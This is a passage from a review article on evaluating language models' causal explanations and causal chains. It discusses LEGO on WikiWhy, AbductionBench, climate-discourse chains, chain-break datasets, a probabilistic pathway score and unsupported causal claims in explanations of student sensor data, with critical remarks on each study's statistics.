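5. The Critic checks whether the draft merely restates the cause and effect, points out collected facts that it overlooks, and adds any common-sense knowledge it needs. The Explainer then revises the draft.

The last step can run several times. In the monsoon example, the Critic objected that the draft ignored the monsoon, which reaches Ceylon around May or June and lasts until September. The Explainer then wrote that the fleet had stayed away to avoid the storms.

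This was a doubtful improvement. A ship that runs before the wind has the wind behind it, and the entry describes the conditions as favourable, so "making good time" is the more natural reading. The dates also fit that reading better. The fleet left Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, on 9 March 1433 and reached the Chinese capital on 22 July. Ceylon lies in the first half of that route, so the ships had probably passed it before the rains began. LEGO brought the explanation closer to the annotator's, which raises F1, but the annotator may have been wrong.

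The "knowledge" in LEGO also comes from the language model itself, because the Knowledge Master is the same model answering questions from memory. He et al. chose this over a Wikipedia search because Wikipedia can't take free-form questions, and because searches in an earlier system had often returned nothing useful. The model's errors can therefore enter the collected facts. In the monsoon example, the Knowledge Master produced the claim that the fleet had left China in early summer with the help of the southwest monsoon, but a wind from the southwest would have blown against ships bound for Southeast Asia.

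### What LEGO gained

The table shows scores on WikiWhy with gpt-3.5-turbo as the underlying model. In ReAct, a model alternates between reasoning and searching, in this case searching Wikipedia.

| | Precision | Recall | Unordered F1 | Ordered F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo alone | 0.609 | 0.620 | 0.615 | 0.508 |
| ReAct | 0.597 | 0.669 | 0.631 | 0.516 |
| LEGO, one round of criticism | 0.611 | 0.708 | 0.656 | 0.538 |
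| LEGO, two rounds | 0.624 | 0.714 | 0.666 | 0.536 |
| LEGO, three rounds | 0.598 | 0.705 | 0.647 | 0.508 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in recall. LEGO's explanations cover more of the ideas in the reference, but the share of their sentences that match it hardly changes. After the third round, unordered F1 falls and ordered F1 returns to its starting value. Text-davinci-003 showed the same decline after the second round. He et al. suggest that further rounds make the explanations longer without adding much useful content.

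Raters accepted 71.3% of gpt-3.5-turbo's explanations as correct (about 107 of 150 votes) and 75.3% of LEGO's (about 113 of 150). This 4-point gain is well within the margin of error on the difference, which is between 10 and 17 points depending on how closely the three raters agreed. Raters would have to judge about 1,900 explanations from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point difference.

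A direct comparison between the two systems gives better evidence. Raters preferred LEGO's explanation in 45.4% of cases and gpt-3.5-turbo's in 20.6% (about 68 votes to 31), with ties in the rest. Even if the three votes on each entry are counted as one, chance alone would produce so large a lead only about 3% of the time. LEGO probably did write explanations that people liked better, but it is less clear that many more of them were correct. Some of the preference may be for more detail. Raters found only 50.6% of LEGO's explanations concise, about the same share as for gpt-3.5-turbo.

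On e-CARE, the share of correct explanations rose from 52.6% to 56.0%. He and colleagues attribute the small size of this gain to the dataset, where each explanation should be one general fact and details about a particular voyage help little.

### Which parts of LEGO helped

He et al. removed parts of LEGO one at a time. Unordered F1 fell from 0.666 to 0.646 with a single analyst, to 0.632 without the Knowledge Master and to 0.630 without the Critic. Each of these versions still beat gpt-3.5-turbo alone.

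When they removed the question-and-answer stage and kept only the drafting and criticism, precision fell with every round. They conclude that self-feedback isn't enough without detailed knowledge to support it. This makes sense, because criticism without new facts can mostly only lead the model to add more text, and each added sentence may differ from what the annotator wrote. But precision only measures similarity to the reference. People did not rate these versions, so we don't know whether the added sentences were irrelevant, false or good.

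The source of the knowledge also seems to have made little difference. LEGO without its Critic scored 0.630, almost the same as ReAct with real Wikipedia searches (0.631). Since questioning itself worked about as well as searching Wikipedia, the model probably had much of the relevant knowledge already and failed to use it in its first draft. That would fit the account by Prystawski and colleagues, in which writing out intermediate facts helps a model combine things it has learned separately. A proper test would replace only LEGO's Knowledge Master with a search engine.

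The Critic's first task is to catch explanations of the form "B because A", which were common in GPT-3's output. It didn't always succeed. In one entry, two heritage railways, the Lynton & Barnstaple and the Walhalla Goldfields, sign a twinning agreement because they are similar and want to exchange volunteers. With text-davinci-003, the explanation still only reworded the cause and effect after two rounds of criticism. With gpt-3.5-turbo, the first revision was also a restatement, and only the second added a general reason, that organisations often form partnerships with similar groups to improve collaboration.

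### Do models revise an explanation when they get new facts?

LEGO relies on the Explainer revising its draft in response to new information. AbductionBench includes a test of this on recent models, though they have to identify a cause rather than explain one. The models read evidence about a series of cyberattacks in four to six instalments and name the responsible group after each instalment. In 78.5% of 400 runs, they gave the same name every time. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong.

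Asking more questions did not reliably help either. In several tasks, mostly medical ones, the models chose which questions to ask or which tests to order. A judge rated 52% of Gemini-3.8-Flash's actions as relevant at the start and 25% at the last step measured, and the other seven models showed a similar decline. Part of the decline occurs because only the harder cases go on for long. Still, it is consistent with LEGO, where a second round of questions lowered F1 slightly, to 0.657.

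Salimi and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning for these tests, or set it to the minimum where they couldn't switch it off. With reasoning on, the models might have revised their answers more often.

### Is writing an explanation harder than choosing one?

AbductionBench tests eight language models on abduction, which means inferring an explanation from observations. It uses 50 cases from each of 27 datasets. The models range from Qwen-3.5-2B to GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026.

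On e-CARE, average accuracy was 82.8% when models chose between given options and 47.5% when they wrote an explanation. Salimi and colleagues conclude that proposing an explanation is harder than recognising one.

However, the two versions of e-CARE seem to test different skills. The appendix lists the published tasks as "cause selection" and "explanation of supplied pair". In the first, the model reads that Tom burnt his fingers and picks the likelier of two causes. In the second, it is given both the copper block and the burnt fingers and must state the general fact that connects them. According to the appendix, AbductionBench's own versions may differ from the published ones. But the earlier survey by Salimi and colleagues includes its full prompts, which follow this division exactly. If AbductionBench's versions do too, the 35-point gap is between scores for choosing a cause and scores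 for explaining a causal link.

The scoring also widens the gap. With two options, a model that knows 65.6% of the answers and guesses the rest will get 82.8% right on average, so guessing could account for half of the difference. On the written version, the judge accepts only explanations that match the reference.

In the survey, where the judge saw no reference, the gap is reversed. The eleven models chose the right cause 84.3% of the time on average, while the judge accepted about 90% of their explanations. Salimi and colleagues caution that this contrast is hard to interpret because the two tasks are scored differently.

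ART, a dataset of short stories, is a better match because both of its versions ask what happened between two events. In AbductionBench, accuracy on ART fell from 84.5% to 38.2% when models had to write the answer instead of choosing it. One story begins with a wife having a public holiday off and ends with a relaxing evening on the couch. The right option is that the couple spent the day cycling at a lake. A hiking trip would explain the evening just as well, but the judge's instructions would probably lead it to reject that answer.

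The clearest evidence of a real gap comes from medical diagnosis, where fewer answers are acceptable. In the survey, GPT-5.4 put the right disease among its top three 98.7% of the time when it had a list of candidates, and 63.0% of the time when it didn't. This resembles GPT-3's difficulty with WikiWhy questions that left out the cause. Performance seems to drop most when models have to come up with the cause themselves, which the explanation task doesn't require.

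### How much does a larger model help?

The models in the survey answered e-CARE from one direct instruction, without critics or searches. Larger models did better at both tasks.

| Model | Weights | Chose the right cause | Explanation accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 78.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 83.0 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 87.0 | 94.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 76.0 | 84.4 |
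| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 87.2 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | undisclosed | 88.0 | 93.6 |

The gains from larger models flatten out. At choosing causes, Qwen2.5 improved about as much going from 3 to 7 billion weights as it did going from 7 to 72 billion. Above that size, the models' scores are too close to rank with confidence, and all are below the human average of 92.0%.

Judges accepted the larger Llama 3.1 model's explanations 8 points more often than the smaller one's, while LEGO added 3 or 4 points to gpt-3.5-turbo. The comparison is rough because the studies used different judges, but it suggests that using a better model with a plain prompt can improve explanations more than adding an elaborate procedure to a weaker model.

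### When does written reasoning help?

For most of its tasks, AbductionBench compares a prompt that asks for a direct answer with one that asks for a chain of thought first. Salimi and colleagues report that a chain of thought helps when the model has to derive the explanation by linking premises or findings, but often hurts when the explanation is open-ended.

The table gives accuracy on example tasks, first with a direct answer and then with a chain of thought. It leaves out the Qwen models, which did not complete many of their chain-of-thought runs, and two smaller Gemma models.

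| Task | GPT-5.6-Luna | Gemini-3.8-Flash | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fact missing from an argument (NeuLR) | 58.7 → 64.7 | 68.7 → 66.0 | 54.0 → 70.7 |
| Find the facts missing from a proof (ProofWriter) | 37.3 → 40.0 | 40.0 → 44.0 | 42.0 → 47.3 |
| Diagnose a patient (MedCaseReasoning) | 62.0 → 66.0 | 54.4 → 60.7 | 49.3 → 54.0 |
| Propose a mechanism in materials science (Matter to Mechanism) | 76.7 → 64.7 | 59.3 → 60.7 | 69.3 → 53.3 |
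| Explain an unlikely everyday outcome (UNcommonsense) | 78.7 → 78.7 | 71.3 → 70.0 | 66.0 → 58.0 |

The chain of thought raised scores by about 5 points on average on the first three tasks and lowered them by about 6 on the last two. With 50 cases per task, any single cell is weak evidence, but the pattern is fairly consistent. It is probably weaker across all open-ended tasks, since these examples illustrate it best. On two sets of scientific hypotheses, for instance, GPT-5.6-Luna lost 6 and 7 points, while the other two models changed by no more than 2.

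The paper's most dramatic example doesn't support the claim very well. The score of Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, fell from 40.0% to 2.7% on UniADILR, a dataset the paper cites as open-ended. But the paper's appendix classes the task as formal reasoning, and the scoring software requires an exact match with the right answer, so answers in the wrong format could explain such a steep drop.

The losses on the last two tasks don't necessarily mean the explanations got worse. A model that considers several possibilities before answering may settle on a less obvious one that is just as good but doesn't match the reference.

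### Why do longer chains go with more errors?

AbductionBench also relates accuracy to the number of steps in a chain of thought. On short inputs, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5% of the time when it wrote two steps and 53.1% when it wrote eight. Gemini-3.8-Flash's accuracy fell from 74.2% at six steps to 47.9% at twelve. Accuracy can also be low when chains are very short. Gemma-4-31B was right 18.4% of the time with one step, compared with 78.6% with six.

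The extra steps did not necessarily cause the errors. A model may write more when a case is hard, and it is more likely to get hard cases wrong however much it writes. Suppose a model gets 80% of 100 easy cases right and 40% of 100 hard ones, regardless of how long its reasoning is. If it writes a long chain for 20 of the easy cases and 80 of the hard ones, it would get 48% of the cases with long chains right, compared with 72% of the rest.

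- Short chains: (80 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.4) / 100 = 72% right
- Long chains: (20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.4) / 100 = 48% right

Long chains look 24 percentage points less accurate than short ones, even though they don't reduce accuracy. Even if long chains raised accuracy on hard cases to 50%, they would still be right only 56% of the time overall and look worse than short ones.

Salimi and colleagues say their finding is only an association. They found the same decline when they analyzed short, medium and long inputs separately, which rules out input length as the whole explanation. But inputs of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. A model might also start well, run into a contradiction and keep writing because it fails to resolve it, in which case the error would cause the longer output.

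### Turning reasoning on and off

Researchers can get around part of this problem by testing a model on the same cases with and without its built-in reasoning, or "thinking". Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) did this with 13 models in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*. Each model had to write one sentence that reconciles two seemingly contradictory statements. For example, Cassie can hate coffee and still buy it every day if it is her job to fetch coffee for her colleagues.

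An explanation succeeds if it doesn't contradict the first statement and, together with that statement, makes the second one likely. This is close to the looser reading of the WikiWhy formula, in which the cause and the steps make the effect expected. Since any such explanation counts, the judge, Gemma-4-31B, can grade without a reference explanation.

The judge seems usable but imperfect. It accepted only 2% to 6% of explanations that the researchers designed to sound relevant without resolving anything. Two of the researchers also graded 104 explanations. The judge agreed with them in 77% and 72% of cases, about as often as they agreed with each other (76%).

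Thinking raised the success rate of all 13 models, by about 14 points on average. The table shows the success rates of five of them in per cent.

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion weights | 13.3 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion weights | 44.1 | 54.4 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 35.4 | 62.1 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 62.1 | 62.6 |

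With thinking, gpt-5.6-luna matched gpt-5.6-sol without it, while sol barely changed. The improvement came from explanations that made the second statement more likely. In 8 of the 13 models, explanations contradicted the first statement slightly more often with thinking than without.

For at least the open models, the researchers used a higher temperature with thinking than without, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of thinking. The temperature difference is unlikely to explain gains this large, since a higher temperature lowered the quality of explanations in earlier experiments.

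These results seem to conflict with AbductionBench, where a chain of thought often hurt open-ended explanation. Built-in thinking comes from special training, so it may work better than reasoning requested by a prompt. The difference in grading may matter just as much. AbductionBench scores answers against a reference explanation, whereas Chan and colleagues accept any adequate explanation, as one would want to when judging explanations of lost working days. Regrading AbductionBench's open-ended answers without the references would show how much of the drop in scores reflects worse explanations.

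Among explanations written with thinking on, however, longer outputs were again more likely to fail. Doubling the length was associated with 44% lower odds of success, equivalent to a drop from a 60% chance of success to about 46%. Chan and colleagues compared outputs from the same model and tried to control for difficulty using the share of 100 human annotators who had called each pair of statements a contradiction. This share predicted failure, but it is only a rough guide to how hard a contradiction is for a model to explain away, so difficulty could still account for some of the association.

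Both findings may well be true. Some reasoning helps compared with none, but a model that reasons at length may be making no progress. Across models, longer reasoning doesn't guarantee better explanations. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 used about 5,200 tokens per explanation, while gpt-5.6-sol used about 120 and succeeded more often. To find out whether the extra tokens do harm, researchers would have to test the same model on the same pairs under randomly assigned limits on reasoning length.

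## Does every link in a generated chain hold, and does the chain hold as a whole?

An overall grade for an explanation doesn't show where it goes wrong. If a model explains that coal use leads to lost working days through air pollution and illness, someone can check separately whether coal use pollutes the air, whether polluted air makes people ill, and whether ill people stay at home. Researchers have tried such checks on thousands of chains, but the results are hard to interpret. A chain can also fail even when every link is true.

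### Chains for 276 claims about the climate

*Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues, 2025) had nine language models write causal chains for 276 cause-effect pairs. Specialists in argumentation had taken the pairs from debates about climate change, 95 from Reddit and 181 from X, and reworded each cause and effect as a noun phrase, such as "CO2 emissions" and "ocean acidification". The models included GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, all of which newer models have since replaced.

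The prompt defined a causal chain and asked for all possible chains between the two events. One chain from climate change to flooding, for example, goes through excessive rainfall. The prompt included no sample chains like this one, because they could have influenced how many chains the models wrote and how long and detailed those chains were.

Allein and colleagues report 16,230 chains with 83,688 links, but their table adds up to 17,095 chains. The difference is exactly the 865 chains that o1 wrote for the Reddit pairs. Mistral Nemo wrote about four chains per pair and o1 about nine, while Nvidia's Llama 3.1 Nemotron wrote 173 for a single pair. Most models averaged four or five links per chain, but Microsoft's Phi-4-mini produced one chain with 523 links, presumably because it got stuck in a loop.

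Most models tended to generate shorter chains when they generated more of them for the same pair, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.42. Allein and colleagues expected the opposite. A simple explanation would be that a model's answers have roughly the same total length.

### Checking one link at a time

To test the links, Allein and colleagues asked each model yes-or-no questions about the chains it had written. For the link from excessive rainfall to flooding, the questions would be:

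- **Forward:** Does excessive rainfall cause flooding?
- **Reversed:** Does flooding cause excessive rainfall?
- **Forward, passive:** Is flooding caused by excessive rainfall?
- **Reversed, passive:** Is excessive rainfall caused by flooding?

The models affirmed most of the forward links. This shows that they are consistent, but it is weak evidence that the links are true, since a model that wrote a false link from memory will probably affirm it from the same memory.

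The models also affirmed about half of the reversed links. Allein and colleagues had expected a model that understands causal direction to reject these links, because a cause should come before its effect.

The passive questions test whether the wording affects the answer. Allein and colleagues measured disagreement as the share of links for which the active and passive questions got different answers, first among all links and then among only those that got at least one yes. On both measures, disagreement was between 0.09 and 0.24 for forward links and between 0.25 and 0.51 for reversed ones.

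### Do the models go by association?

Allein and colleagues conclude that models make these judgements mainly by association rather than causal reasoning. On this view, a model answers yes because rain and floods often appear together in its training text, whichever one the question names as the cause.

The models affirmed links more often in the forward direction than in reverse, so they evidently make some use of direction. A model that had only learned that two things go together would affirm a link equally often in both directions.

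Some of the reversed links are also true, as Allein and colleagues point out. Warming melts ice, and with less ice to reflect sunlight, the Earth absorbs more heat and warms further. A model that affirms both directions of this link is correct. Climate change involves many such feedback loops, and nobody has counted how many of the reversed links are true, so we can't tell how many of the yes answers were mistakes.

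The passive test is less informative than it looks, because disagreement depends on how often a model answers yes. If a model answers yes to each wording independently with probability p, its two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 0.18 when p is 0.9, as it might be for forward links, and 0.50 when p is 0.5, as it might be for reversed links. The reported disagreement rises similarly from forward to reversed links, so the low figures for forward links may only mean that the models nearly always answered yes. The highest figures for reversed links are about what random guessing would produce.

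Allein and colleagues suspect that the models rely on word order, because texts usually mention a cause before its effect. If they do, they should say yes to the reversed passive question more often than to the active version, because the passive puts rainfall before flooding, as the original chain did. The two measures count disagreements but don't record their direction, so they can't confirm this. Each test also ran only once, and some answers might have changed on a second run with the same wording.

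The two wordings can also differ slightly in meaning. Most people would agree that floods cause deaths, but they might hesitate if asked whether deaths are caused by floods, because most deaths have other causes.

A cleaner test would use links that cannot run backwards, such as a volcanic eruption causing a cool summer. If models also affirmed half of these links when reversed, the case for association would be much stronger.

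### When the test rejects a sound chain

Allein and colleagues also combined the link tests into a test of whole chains. A chain has "integrity" if the judging model answers yes to every forward link and no to every reversed one. Each model judged its own chains and those of the others. Chains from models trained to reason at length generally passed more often than the rest, although GPT-4o's also did well.

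This rule counts feedback loops as errors. In the chain from warming to melting ice to rising seas, for example, melting ice also adds to the warming. If a model correctly answers yes to the first reversed link, the chain will fail, though it might pass with a less knowledgeable model.

The rule is also very strict on long chains. If a judge has an independent 50% chance of affirming each reversed link, a four-link chain has a 1 in 16 chance of passing the reversed questions. The share of chains that pass may therefore depend mostly on the judge's tendency to answer yes.

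In *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, a follow-up study on the same 276 pairs, Allein and Moens (2026) no longer use models as judges because they consider the models' causal reasoning too unstable. Instead, they check links against 1,560 cause-effect pairs that they collected by hand from United Nations climate reports. This gives the links outside support, but the collection is too small to settle every link, and a link that the reports don't mention may still be true.

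One of Allein and Moens's methods uses a search procedure to build chains event by event. The reward is 1 if the chain reaches the given effect and 0 if it doesn't, whether or not the steps are true. They chose this reward because scoring every step would require a complete list of true causal relations, which doesn't exist.

### What human raters made of the chains

Ten master's and doctoral students from a communication faculty judged 36 of o1's chains, with four students judging each chain. By majority vote, they found that 27 chains had integrity and 24 were logically coherent. Allein and colleagues say this confirms that the chains are sound.

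However, the students hardly agreed with one another. Their kappa was 0.084 for integrity and 0.035 for coherence, barely above chance. Four raters who each approved three quarters of all chains at random would uphold about 27 of 36 by at least three votes to one. The result therefore shows that the students were inclined to approve, but not which chains deserved it. (Agreement would also be low if all 36 chains were about equally good.)

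The students disagreed with the models on half of the chains, which is also what chance would produce. For each of 18 cause-effect pairs, Allein and colleagues had picked one chain that the models tended to accept and one that the models tended to reject. Because the models' verdicts were split evenly, raters who ignored the content would be expected to disagree with them half the time.

One disputed chain runs from climate change to ocean acidification, the death of shell-forming organisms, disrupted food webs, collapsing fish populations and finally species at risk of extinction. All four students upheld it and most of the models rejected it. The models may have done so because one link also runs in reverse, since collapsing fish populations disrupt food webs. But the students missed or excused a real flaw in the first link, which is at best loosely worded. Seawater becomes more acidic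 because it absorbs carbon dioxide, so acidification and climate change are both effects of the same emissions.

Vague instructions may explain some of the disagreement among the students. For *ClimateCause*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) had two experts in linguistics and argumentation mark causal relations in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The experts agreed perfectly on which of the first 11 statements were causal, but no better than chance on which words expressed the causal relation. Most of the differences came from unclear guidelines and gaps in the experts' knowledge of the subject, and each usually accepted the other's reading after an explanation.

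### How true links can make a false chain

*ReCo* (Xiong, Ding et al., 2022) describes two ways a chain can fail even though each link is true on its own.

In a **threshold effect**, the first event causes the second, but not strongly enough to cause the third. Swimming in the sea makes people swallow salt water, and swallowing salt water causes dehydration, but a swimmer swallows tens of millilitres and dehydration takes hundreds. Allein and colleagues give a subtler example, in which cold narrows blood vessels, which raises blood pressure, which causes a stroke and then death. A doctor might accept every link, but cold weather seldom raises anyone's blood pressure enough to kill them.

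In **scene drift**, the middle event means different things in the two links. For example, playing games leads to disputes, and disputes lead to red cards, but the first dispute is between people playing a video game and the second is between a footballer and a referee. Similarly, acne involves bacteria and bacteria cause salmonellosis, but the bacteria are different.

Both problems undermine calculations like the earlier one from coal to absence, which assumes that people miss work equally often in dirty air, whatever made it dirty. A similar assumption fails for salt water, because people who have swallowed it may often be dehydrated, but those who swallowed it while swimming usually aren't.

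To see how common such breaks are, Xiong and colleagues joined cause-effect pairs from two large databases into chains of five events, 1,400 in English and 2,911 in Chinese. Each pair came with a sentence stating the causal relation. Annotators then marked the first link where a chain broke and gave the reason. The published counts and scores imply that only 55 of the 224 English chains in the test set (about 25%) held to the end, as did 91 of the 490 Chinese chains (19%).

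Chains written by a language model should break less often than chains that software built by matching event names across cause-effect pairs, because the model has the cause and the effect in its context when it writes each step. But the risk returns when researchers merge several chains into one network, as Allein and Moens do. If one chain links forest damage to pollution, and another links pollution to lung damage, the merged network may contain a path from forest damage to lung damage that no model wrote. "Pollution" could mean sediment in rivers in the first chain and smoke in the air in the second.

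How well established a causal link is can also depend on place. One IPCC statement in *ClimateCause* assigns high confidence to the claim that 1.5°C of warming will bring heavier rain and more flooding to most regions of Africa and Asia, but only medium confidence to the same claim for Europe. The dataset therefore records place and time separately for each relation.

The annotators in Xiong and colleagues' study agreed with each other far more than the communication students did, with a kappa of 0.76 for English and 0.78 for Chinese. The breaks in their chains were probably more obvious, but the annotators also had a more precise question to answer. They had to find the first break, which is easier to do consistently than deciding whether a chain is coherent.

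Detecting breaks automatically was difficult at the time. The system that Xiong and colleagues trained judged 71.8% of the English test cases correctly, but labelling every chain reliable would have scored 65.7%.

*From Cause to Effect* (2026), which has models write the events between a cause and an effect in a video, also replaces the overall verdict with precise questions. Each reference chain comes with several multiple-choice questions that require knowing the intermediate events. A language model answers them using only the generated chain, so it should do worse if that chain omits or distorts a crucial event. The test measures the chain's content rather than its wording, but like other reference-based scores, it may penalize a different chain that is just as good.

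### A score for the whole pathway

Yes-or-no questions also hide how strong a link is. Losing a job can cause homelessness, but it usually doesn't. Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, propose a score that combines the strengths of all the links. They consider how well a pathway explains a rare event, the target. Some events in the pathway are root causes, which the pathway doesn't try to explain. The score is

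pathway score = 1 − log P(all events in the pathway | do(root causes)) / log P(target)

where "do" means that something makes the root causes happen, as in an experiment. If the root causes make everything else certain, the first probability is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the score is 1. The score is 0 if the pathway remains as unlikely as the target was to begin with. It is negative if the pathway is even less likely than that, so that the explanation is harder to believe than the event it explains.

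One of their examples has four events, and each event after the first can happen only if the previous one does. The first, B₁, has a probability of 1 in 1,000. B₂ always follows B₁. B₃ follows B₂ in 1 case in 1,000, and the target B₄ follows B₃ in 1 case in 100. The target therefore has a probability of 10⁻³ × 1 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸. The score depends on which events count as root causes.

| Root causes | Probability of the other events | Score |
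|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| B₁ | 10⁻⁵ | 3/8 |
| B₁ and B₃ | 10⁻² | 3/4 |
| B₁, B₃ and B₄ | 1 | 1 |

With B₁ and B₃ as root causes, only the last step still depends on chance, and the score is 1 − 2/8 = 3/4. Adding B₂ as a root cause would not raise the score, because B₂ was bound to happen after B₁. Adding the target itself would raise the score to 1 but leave the target unexplained. Haghighat and Janzing therefore prefer explanations with few root causes and accept a score somewhat below 1.

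They also show that strong links don't guarantee a strong pathway. Here is their example with an invented story and numbers. The probability that a small meteorite lands in a certain street on any given day is 10⁻¹⁰. If one lands, it has a 1 in 100 chance of cutting the power line, and a cut line always causes a power cut. Ordinary faults also cause a power cut on 1 day in 100.

Each link is strong on its own. The probability that a meteorite cuts the line rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻² with the landing, so this link scores 1 − 2/12, or 0.83. The link from the severed line to the power cut scores 1. But the pathway as a whole scores just below 0, because even with a meteorite in the street, the full sequence has a probability of only 1 in 100, and a power cut was about that likely anyway.

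A true but improbable story can score badly, because the score measures how far the root causes would lead one to expect the rest of the story. If a meteorite really did cut the line, one could name the hit as a second root cause, which would raise the score to 1 and amount to admitting that the hit was a fluke. Each added detail that isn't certain lowers the score, because all the events named in the pathway have to happen.

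Multiplying the probabilities of a chain's links can give a distorted score when there are threshold effects or scene drift. Haghighat and Janzing's framework offers a partial remedy for each. It addresses threshold effects by defining events by their size, so "swallows salt water" could become "swallows at least half a litre of salt water". It addresses scene drift by allowing a pathway to include an ordinary circumstance as a separate event.

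To illustrate the second remedy, suppose that winter lasts half the year. A house's heating is always off in summer and is off on 1 winter day in 1,000, and the pipes freeze whenever it is off in winter. (The probabilities follow another of their examples, and the house is invented.) With the ordinary frequencies, "The heating was off, so the pipes froze" scores only 0.09, because the heating is off all summer without the pipes freezing. Adding winter to the pathway raises the score to 0.91.

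### A model's pathway to homelessness

Haghighat and Janzing tried the score on a pathway they had asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to write, explaining how an imaginary person in the United States became homeless long-term. In separate conversations, they asked the same model how likely each event was to result from the one before.

| Event | Probability given the previous event |
|---|---|
| A: a man has schizophrenia and cannot get medication reliably | root cause |
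| B: he loses three jobs in two years | 0.55 |
| C: his savings run out and his landlord evicts him | 0.80 |
| D: he has no family support, as his parents are dead and his only sibling has cut contact | 0.05 |
| E: he lives on the streets for more than 18 months | 0.20 |

The product of the four probabilities is 0.0044. The model put the overall probability of long-term homelessness at 0.0005, so the score is 1 − log 0.0044 / log 0.0005, or about 0.29. The weakest link is from C to D, because an eviction doesn't normally make a sibling break off contact. According to the pathway's description, the cause was a threatening incident during a psychotic episode, so D should follow from A. Counting D as a second root cause instead raises the score to about 0.68.

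The score located a real fault that a reader could easily miss in a fluent story, but part of the fault came from how the researchers read the answer. The model had displayed the events in a single column, while its list of arrows had no link from C to D and had both C and D leading to E. Haghighat and Janzing noticed the contradiction and say they chose the example because it was instructive. They report that the pathway in the list of arrows scored higher.

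The numbers are also unreliable. The model's answer about the last link put long-term homelessness at roughly 0.2% of the population, four times the figure used in the formula. Using 0.2% would lower the score from 0.29 to 0.13. The question about that link also left out the eviction, and including it would surely have raised the estimate of 0.20.

Asking a model for probabilities can therefore reveal that they are inconsistent with the causal chain it generated. Haghighat and Janzing emphasise that this check can't show the chain is true, because the same model produces both and may get both wrong. They suggest that future systems could take the probabilities from data.

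### Mechanisms that the data do not support

A chain can be plausible in general but unfounded in a particular case. Stress often disturbs sleep, but that doesn't mean stress kept a certain student awake last Tuesday. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of mistake in explanations of data from phones and other devices. The data came from three long-running studies of American college students and included activity, sleep and mood.

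The researchers picked days on which a student was much less active, slept much less or felt much worse than usual. Three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano, then generated explanations of what might have contributed to the change. Varying the prompts and the amount of data produced 14,922 explanations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each one for 16 kinds of overreach, including a cause that the data do not support and a mechanism that could not be observed in the data. An explanation's score is the share of the 16 that it contains.

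With an open prompt, scores in the three studies averaged between 0.14 and 0.17, or a little over two kinds of overreach per explanation. Unsupported causal claims were the most common problem. On average, explanations contained 30% to 39% of the three kinds of unsupported causal claim. Errors about the order of events were very rare. The models typically described the unusual day correctly and then added a cause without evidence in the data, such as stress or social withdrawal.

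In one case, the record listed 25.67 hours of sleep for a day marked as unusually poor sleep. This was probably a data error, but GPT-5-nano called the value unusual for the student and suggested causes that the data did not establish.

A stricter prompt that required the models to use only the evidence provided, and not to propose causes they couldn't trace to it, lowered the average scores by 37% to 42% (lower is better). GPT-5-nano improved most, from about 0.21 to 0.08, while Qwen improved by only 6% to 18%. Even with the strict prompt, Llama wrote in one case that it couldn't determine the reason for a student's low activity, but then suggested possible reasons anyway.

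More data did not reliably help. In the study that also recorded the students' classes and deadlines, the average score under the open prompt was 0.170 with the least data and 0.168 with the most. The model can use a recorded deadline to build a story about stress, but the deadline doesn't show that the student was stressed. In the other two studies, scores did fall with the most data.

These scores probably overstate the problem for the open prompt, which asked what may have contributed to the day. A model could hardly answer without naming a possible cause, and the judge was told to disregard common sense and outside knowledge. The validation was also limited. Two of the researchers checked 100 explanations and agreed in 75% of cases on whether there was any overreach, but the published figures don't compare their ratings with the judge's.

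The same rubric would be too strict for WikiWhy, which requires outside knowledge. A grader using it could mark "sick people cannot work" as speculation unless the record mentioned it. A fairer rubric would separate general claims from claims about the specific case. General knowledge is enough to say that coal smoke can make people too ill to work, but saying that it kept a particular worker at home requires evidence about that worker.

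## Does training teach a model to reason or bring out what it could already do?

If a model explains how coal smoke leads to lost working days without mentioning illness, it may not know that smoke makes people ill, or it may know this and fail to write it down. Training can fix either problem, so a better score afterwards doesn't show which one the model had. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether training teaches reasoning or brings it out, mostly over reinforcement learning in mathematics. The evidence so far suggests that such training mainly makes a model more reliable at using abilities it already has. Under some conditions it also teaches new ways to combine them.

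### What success and failure can prove

If a new prompt lets a model succeed without giving away the answer, the model already had the ability, because prompting doesn't change the weights. Failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing. In the story experiments by Liu and colleagues, Qwen1.5 failed at adapting endings with an instruction alone but did well with one exemplar. Anyone who had tried only the instruction would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

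Success after training can have several explanations, and each predicts something different about the untrained model.

| What training may have changed | What one would then expect |
|---|---|
| Format | The untrained model does about as well once an exemplar shows it the format. |
| Knowledge | The untrained model gets direct questions about the missing fact wrong, but does well if the prompt supplies the fact. |
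| Skill | The untrained model knows the facts and the format but can't combine the facts. The trained model can, even with facts that weren't in its training examples. |
| Reliability | The untrained model already succeeds now and then if it gets many attempts. |

In the coal example, researchers could ask the model directly, before training, what coal smoke does to people's health. If it answers correctly, training can't have taught it that fact.

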